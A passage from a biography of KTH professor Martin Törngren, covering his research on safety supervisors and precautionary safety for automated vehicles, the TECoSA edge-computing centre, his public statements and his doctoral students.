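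The 2018 paper is a proposal, which its authors call a position paper and problem formulation. They had not built or tested the supervisor. They found it difficult to write constraints that cover every relevant hazard, and they warned that switching between the channels could cause new kinds of failure. They had not yet included cyberattacks, and they acknowledged many long discussions about which channel should do what.

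Performance limitations are the hardest problem for the design. If the main channel overlooks a pedestrian, a simpler supervisor may overlook the same one. More cautious sensing might catch some of these cases, but it could also make the truck brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there. A supervisor with perception as good as the main channel's would be just as hard to verify. The paper does not resolve this, but it notes that a more controlled operational design domain, such as a separate lane for automated vehicles, would remove many of the hazards.

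### AD-EYE

KTH used the simulation platform AD-EYE to test safety concepts for automated driving early in development. *AD-EYE* (Mohan and Törngren, 2019) describes how the platform connects the commercial program PreScan, which simulates roads, traffic and sensor readings, to the open-source software Autoware, which drives the simulated vehicle as the main channel. Engineers can change the weather, road friction or sensor positions and run the same scenario again. They can also inject faults, such as dead pixels in a camera image.

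In a case study, Mohan and Törngren used the platform to try out the supervisor architecture. Both channels could control the simulated vehicle, and the supervisor could disconnect the main channel and start a safe stop. The main channel used simulated sensors, but the supervisor received the true positions of everything around the vehicle. The experiment therefore tested the connection between the channels but not whether a supervisor with real sensors would notice danger in time.

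The preliminary results helped the researchers check some design assumptions, such as the field of view certain sensors need, but the AD-EYE platform was too immature for them to work through all the requirements. It also relied on ROS, widely used robotics software that offers no firm timing guarantees, so it could not reproduce some of the scheduling and real-time effects that Törngren had studied early in his career. Mohan and Törngren accepted this limitation because they wanted to test what the functions should do before choosing the computers. By then, about nine master's students and three full-time employees had worked on projects using the platform.

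### Visits, Data Frame and doctoral students

Törngren made two research visits to the United States in 2018. From March to May he was at Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, hosted by Dinesh Verma, and gave a talk on safety supervisors. In 2019 he, Verma and four co-authors published two papers on systems built from bought-in components, one about what to do when the components become obsolete.

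From October to December he returned to Berkeley, this time to mechanical engineering, where Francesco Borrelli hosted him. He lectured there and at NASA's Ames research centre on the safety of autonomous systems. In 2019 he, Lars Svensson and two others published a method for planning a vehicle's path at the limits of its handling. An emergency manoeuvre may need this, because a path that is safe on dry asphalt can be impossible on ice.

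In 2016 Törngren co-founded his second company, Data Frame AB, which connects the data in different engineering tools through open standards. iFEST had worked on the same problem.

Six of his doctoral students graduated between January 2016 and June 2019. Jonas Westman, who graduated after Behere in 2016, used contracts between components to specify safety-critical systems. These were similar to the design contracts that Törngren had proposed with Lee. Thilo Friedrich (2017) studied computing systems for particle accelerators.

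Xinhai Zhang (2017) worked on software that helps engineers choose an architecture for distributed computers. A study he wrote with Mohan, Törngren and two others won a best paper award that year. It examined the gap between academic methods for choosing an architecture and what the car industry uses.

Didem Gürdür (January 2019) studied how data analysis and visualisation can help engineers understand complex systems. She and Törngren wrote *Design Thinking and Systems Thinking for Cyber Physical Systems* (2018), which criticised engineers for meeting new challenges with methods developed years ago. Jinzhi Lu (June 2019) developed a framework for linking design tools and worked with Törngren on a tool chain for aircraft engines.

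### Public statements

Törngren also took part in public debate, mostly about automated vehicles and engineering education. In September 2015 he discussed self-driving cars on the Swedish television programme *Gomorron Sverige*. According to KTH's *Professor Martin Törngren in SVT news show Gomorron Sverige* (2015), KTH, Ericsson and Scania were working together to let cars communicate with each other and with the road infrastructure. His CV lists a 2016 interview on Swedish Radio about threats to cars and a digital society, and a popular lecture in March 2019 on how digitalisation affects people.

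Törngren was more critical of the industry in his Washington talk the following month. He compared automated driving to the gold rush of 1849, with companies investing billions in the hope of trillions and all digging in the same place. They competed for the same skilled people and did little broad collaboration. He said that safety engineering methods and standards were "seriously lagging", with separate standards and communities for malfunctions, performance limitations and cybersecurity.

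He also criticised road tests that relied on a safety driver, calling them "not well controlled". He argued that the aerospace industry uses simulation and rigorous processes to minimise risky tests. He considered it unhelpful to blame the victim, the technology or the safety driver after an accident, because a pedestrian on the road, a technical failure and a lapse by a person working alone were all to be expected. Better automation makes the driver's job harder in one respect, because drivers get less practice and are left with the most difficult situations.

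In the same talk he called for changes in education and for lifelong learning, and said the low status of education was a problem. He and Tor Ericson had raised this in August 2018 in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, replying to an article by the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise about the supply of skilled workers. In their headline, they agreed with the employers about cooperation but added that the status of education had to rise.

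## TECoSA, recent research and present role, 2020–2026

A vehicle's sensors can't detect a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, so neither the driving software nor the safety supervisor that Törngren and colleagues proposed in 2018 can take the pedestrian into account. A camera on a lamp post across the street might have a clear view, and a computer beside it could find the pedestrian in the image and warn the car by radio. This is edge computing, which puts computers near the devices that use them instead of in a distant data centre. The short distance saves time, and the images don't have to be sent elsewhere.

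Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the warning arrives when the pedestrian is 25 metres ahead. With half a second to react and firm braking (8 m/s²), the car stops in 19 metres. If the warning comes half a second late, the car hits the pedestrian at 14 km/h, and if it comes a full second late, at about 40 km/h.

A wrong message can be worse than none. If the roadside computer misses the pedestrian and reports a clear street, a car that relies on the report may pass the van faster than it would have without it. An attacker could also forge a warning to make the car brake hard in front of a truck. A cautious carmaker might let messages slow the car but never speed it up. A false "all clear" would then do no harm, but the car would lose much of the time the system could have saved, and forged warnings could still make it brake.

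In *Industrial Edge-based Cyber-Physical Systems*, Törngren, Thompson and colleagues (2021) found similar needs in factories, power grids and defence, drawing largely on discussions with companies. They pointed out that engineers normally certify a safety-critical system and then change it as little as possible, whereas a connected system needs upgrades as people learn about new risks. They were unsure how to do both at a reasonable cost. No single company puts the whole system together, either. For example, a city may own the camera, a telecoms operator the network and a carmaker the brakes.

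### TECoSA

Törngren has worked on these problems mainly through TECoSA (Trustworthy Edge Computing Systems and Applications), a KTH research centre. The centre opened on 26 March 2020 with Törngren as director and 13 industrial partners, according to KTH's *A new center for edge computing*. Because of the pandemic, it held its first general meeting online and postponed the celebrations.

In an interview for the launch, he said it was very important that future systems be trustworthy. He said strong market forces were driving the introduction of cyber-physical systems, and "this might not yield the right level trustworthiness". He did not elaborate, but the lamp-post camera is a possible example. A city can easily see whether the warnings arrive, but it can't easily check whether the supplier has protected them against forgery, so a supplier can skimp on protection and offer a lower price.

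Vinnova's *Trustworthy Edge Computing Systems and Applications (TECoSA)* lists a first grant to the centre of SEK 36 million for March 2020 to December 2024, and its *Trustworthy Edge Computing Systems and Applications* (2024) lists a second of the same amount for November 2024 to December 2029. The grants provide about SEK 7 million a year, roughly three times the budget of the ICES network, so TECoSA can pay for its own research.

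Törngren describes the half-time evaluation, which the centre received before the summer of 2024, as "highly positive". Vinnova's decision to fund a second phase supports this. The number of industrial partners has also risen, to 19 according to TECoSA, which now has three main projects:

- Trustworthiness assurance is about certifying machines that depend on smart infrastructure, such as the car and the lamp-post camera.
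- Industrial edge applications uses test installations to match what factories and other users need with 5G and future 6G networks.
- Edge-AI is about running machine learning on edge computers, including foundation models, which are large models that users can adapt to many tasks.

Törngren now shares the title of director with James Gross, a KTH professor who works on communication networks. Telenor, one of the centre's partners, lists both men as director on its page *TECoSA*, while Törngren's KTH profile mentions only his own directorship. Two KTH schools run the centre. Törngren belongs to industrial engineering and management and Gross to electrical engineering and computer science, so each school probably supplies one director.

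### Evidence that a car is safe

A company that wants to sell a self-driving car has to show that the car is safe before many people have ridden in it. Magnus Gyllenhammar studied this problem as a doctoral student under Törngren while working at Zenseact, a Volvo Cars group company that develops software for automated driving. In 2025 he, his Zenseact colleague Gabriel Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren published "The Road to Safe Automated Driving Systems", a review of 17 methods that can supply evidence of safety, preferably in advance. The methods fall into four groups: designing the car, testing it, judging risk on the road and adapting the car's behaviour as it drives.

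Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, in *Complementary Discussion for Challenge Classification*, list eight challenges for these methods:

- The car's surroundings are uncertain.
- Other road users react to the car in ways that are hard to predict.
- The car is responsible for every driving decision, from the route to the brakes.
- Its functions depend on each other in complicated ways.
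- It has to adapt when one of its parts works less well than usual.
- It has to be extremely dependable, partly because people will compare it with human drivers.
- It may contain machine learning components whose inner workings engineers can't readily check.
- Its software changes often, and each release needs new evidence.

In *Collection of research gaps*, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren rated each problem a method had with a challenge as fundamental, an obstacle or unclear. Test driving on real roads, for example, has fundamental problems with dependability and frequent releases. Suppose a car may cause a fatal crash no more than once in 10 million hours. To show this with 95% confidence by driving alone, a company needs about 30 million hours without such a crash. A thousand cars driving day and night would take almost three and a half years, and the company might have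 to start again with a new software version.

Tests of chosen scenarios are quicker, especially in simulation, but they have fundamental problems with uncertain surroundings, other road users and the car's own decisions. For example, engineers might test whether a car doing 50 km/h can stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, but if the car always slows to 30 km/h near parked vans, that situation never arises. Formal proofs have the same three problems because they cover only the behaviour that someone has written down.

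All the fundamental problems are in the design and testing groups, and none are among the eight methods that work while the car is driving. That is a good argument for moving part of the safety work into the car. But several of these methods are young, and a method can lack a bad rating because nobody has tried it on a complete vehicle. The authors also had a stake in the ratings. They listed a single obstacle for safety supervisors, Törngren's own proposal, which is that the approach may not scale to very complex cars. They listed no fundamental problems or obstacles for precautionary safety, which all three were developing, and gave it only three "unclear" ratings.

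Many of the gaps they found recur across methods. Engineers can't be sure that a list of hazards or scenarios is complete, and they can't quantify how much safety a careful development process adds. Machine learning makes both problems harder. One proposed remedy is a detector that flags images unlike those in the training data, such as one of a horse-drawn carriage on a motorway. The car then depends on the detector, which must be highly reliable and needs updating whenever engineers retrain the main system.

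### From accident rates to speed

Precautionary safety means that a car drives carefully enough for rare dangers it can't yet see. It starts from a quantitative risk norm, which lists types of accidents and the highest acceptable frequency of each. This list is easier to complete than a list of causes because the last entry can be "all other accidents".

In *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (2025), Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren showed how a company could connect the norm to the car's decisions. They built on Andrzej Wardziński's 2008 proposal that a car should choose its behaviour from a model of its situation. This model includes the road, the traffic and the car's own condition, such as how well it can brake. Precautionary safety adds the probability of what may happen next. The car can then rule out any speed or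 path that would lead to too many accidents across all the trips on which cars make the same choice.

For one type of accident, the condition is λ·p(v) ≤ f, where λ is how often the dangerous event happens, p(v) is the probability that it leads to an accident at speed v, and f is the frequency the norm allows.

In an example with invented numbers, a car drives along a street with parked vans. Once in 10,000 hours of driving, a pedestrian steps out within 50 metres ahead of the car, with every distance equally likely. The norm allows one collision in 50,000 hours, which is far too many for a real car but keeps the arithmetic simple. The car may therefore fail to stop in time in one case out of five, so its stopping distance can be at most a fifth of 50 metres, or 10 metres. With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 8 m/s², it can drive at most 33 km/h.

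If a truck is close behind, braking that hard may cause a rear-end collision. If the car brakes at only 4 m/s², the limit falls to 26 km/h. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues examined this combination of a jaywalker and a following vehicle in *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*. In their case study too, the car could brake harder, and so avoid jaywalkers more efficiently, when no vehicle was behind it.

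The same reasoning gives a following distance. Suppose two cars travel at 90 km/h and the second again needs half a second to react. If both can brake at 8 m/s², a gap of 12.5 metres is just enough. If the second car can manage only 6 m/s², it needs 25.5 metres. How much of the extra 13 metres it must keep depends on how often the car in front brakes that hard and how many rear-end collisions the norm allows.

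The manufacturer also has to estimate λ. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues used statistical confidence limits for this in *Uncertainty Aware Data Driven Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (2022). If test cars have driven past parked vans for 15,000 hours without anyone stepping out, the manufacturer can be 95% confident only that someone steps out less than once in 5,000 hours, which allows 21 km/h in the example. After 30,000 hours without an event, the upper estimate falls to once in 10,000 hours and the allowed speed rises to 33 km/h. A new car would start out slow, and its maker could raise the speed as data came in.

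In *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues generalised the method and added separate limits for accidents, injuries and deaths, so a car might accept a slightly higher risk of a harmless bump to avoid a severe injury. They reported safety benefits from using several injury levels, but only in a simulation of the jaywalker and the following vehicle.

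The safety argument holds only if the list of accidents is complete, the models of pedestrians and other drivers are correct, the car's perception system reliably estimates its own uncertainty, and the car can detect when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. If the street in the example is next to a school and people step out ten times as often as the model assumes, a car at 33 km/h would have a collision every 5,000 hours, while its calculations would show that it was meeting the norm.

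If pedestrians learn that automated cars slow down near vans, more of them may step out, and old data will then underestimate λ. More generally, according to the 2025 review, a car's decisions can affect how often it meets dangerous events, so the maker may need data from that version of the software.

Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren list research gaps for 11 of the 20 goals in their argument. They acknowledge that it does not cover every part of designing and building the car, and that it contains no evidence yet that a real car meets any of the goals. A company using the argument could update its model of pedestrians without redoing the safety work on the cameras, as long as the connections between the parts stay the same.

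Zenseact has a commercial interest in this research. It employs three of the 2026 framework's five authors, and the 2025 argument cites two European patent filings that list Gyllenhammar as an inventor. That doesn't make the method wrong, but a test by researchers outside the company would be more useful than another case study by the same group. Gyllenhammar (2025, *Efficient Strategies for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*) did have to defend the approach before Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, an outside expert who has written extensively on automated vehicle safety. Rodrigues de Campos, Törngren and Jonas Fredriksson of Chalmers supervised Gyllenhammar, according to WASP's *PhD Defense* (2025).

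### Statements on machine learning and regulation

Törngren's clearest statements on machine learning since 2020 are in his joint papers. In the 2025 safety argument, he and his co-authors described how to build a perception system that relies on machine learning but still gives reliable estimates as an open research question. They also wrote that safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe, remain an open challenge for complex systems with machine-learning components, despite ISO 8800, a new international standard on AI in road vehicles.

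The centre he directs takes a similar position. According to TECoSA's *Trustworthiness*, machine learning algorithms have no performance guarantees, so companies can't use them directly where lives depend on the result. Attackers can also fool the algorithms without seeing what they have learned. The centre wants engineers to deal with safety both during design and while the system runs, because designing for the worst case makes machines overly cautious in unfamiliar surroundings.

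He has been less specific about regulation. In the 2021 paper on edge computing, he and his co-authors wrote that data from connected vehicles and roads would need coordinated management and regulation. They called for standards for safety-critical communication and listed liability among the unsolved problems. They also warned that edge computing could backfire, and wanted its users to show that it does not add risk. All of these statements are about vehicles, robots and other industrial systems, so they don't show his views on AI risk in general.

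### Present post

Törngren is still professor of embedded control systems in KTH's mechatronics unit. The department is now called Engineering Design in English, but its Swedish name is still *Maskinkonstruktion* ("machine design"). He is responsible for a course on smart cyber-physical systems for sustainability and for doctoral reading courses in real-time systems. He also teaches on a course about AI and management and examines degree projects.

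Törngren also sits on the strategic research committee of Digital Futures, a research centre for digital technology that KTH runs with partners, and chairs its working group on digitalised industry. The projects he leads there include PERCy and CAVeaT, which deals with trials of connected automated vehicles and their trustworthiness. He co-leads two others, Susan's Ride on Campus2030 and a project on industry and the circular economy.

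In September 2025 KTH hosted the 44th SAFECOMP, an international conference on computer safety. Törngren edited the main proceedings with Barbara Gallina and Friedemann Bitsch. Conference organisers usually edit the proceedings, so he was probably one of them. The volume includes *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, by Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues (2025). Subset simulation estimates the probability of a very rare event by splitting it into steps. If there are six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has happened, the event has a probability of one in a million, which a computer can estimate without millions of runs. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren presented their safety argument at a workshop at the conference.

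Törngren supervises five doctoral students. Three are industrial students, who do their research with a company: Rakesh Jayaprakash with Scania, Sina Borrami with Alstom and Konrad Nowosadko with Ericsson. Rafia Inam co-supervises Nowosadko. The other two are Gianfilippo Fornaro, who studies how connected vehicles can balance safety and performance, and Naveen Mohan, who has a licentiate and worked on ARCHER and AD-EYE.

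Jayaprakash has written with Törngren about the move to electric, software-intensive trucks. Borrami works on railway signals, where two computers often check each other. If both are on the same chip, they may share a power supply or a clock, so one fault can disturb both. His papers with Törngren, listed by KTH, are about keeping such parts independent.

### Doctoral graduates

Four of Törngren's students received their doctorates in 2025 and one in February 2026. Lifei Tang, the first, developed ways to detect badly tightened bolts from sensor readings and now works at Atlas Copco, which makes tightening tools. Gyllenhammar received a doctorate in March 2025 and still works at Zenseact.

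José Manuel Gaspar Sánchez, who graduated in June, worked on road users a car can't see. In 2022 he and his colleagues published a method for reasoning about hidden obstacles over time. If a car saw a second ago that the space behind a van was empty, a pedestrian walking at 2 m/s can be at most 2 metres into that space now. The car can therefore drive less cautiously than if it had to assume that someone was at the edge of the van. A 2025 article by Nyberg, Törngren and others extends this kind of reasoning to vehicles that use radio to share what they see.

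Rusyadi Ramli graduated in November 2025 with research on how people from different disciplines can agree on what makes a system trustworthy, and became a postdoctoral researcher in Singapore. Ahmad Terra, the most recent graduate, works at Ericsson Research. Masoumeh Parseh and Lars Svensson finished earlier in the 2020s. Parseh, now at the truck company Einride, studied how a car can reduce the harm from a crash it can no longer avoid. Svensson went to Nordic Forestry Automation.

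With these seven, 26 people have earned doctorates with Törngren as main supervisor or co-supervisor. His CV covers the 19 who graduated by June 2019, and his KTH profile lists all 26, plus two people who took only a licentiate. Most of the doctoral graduates went to companies, including Scania, Alfa Laval and AFRY. Fredrik Asplund and DeJiu Chen became associate professors at KTH, and Didem Gürdür became an assistant professor at Uppsala. Magnus Persson is a local councillor in Solna, just outside Stockholm.
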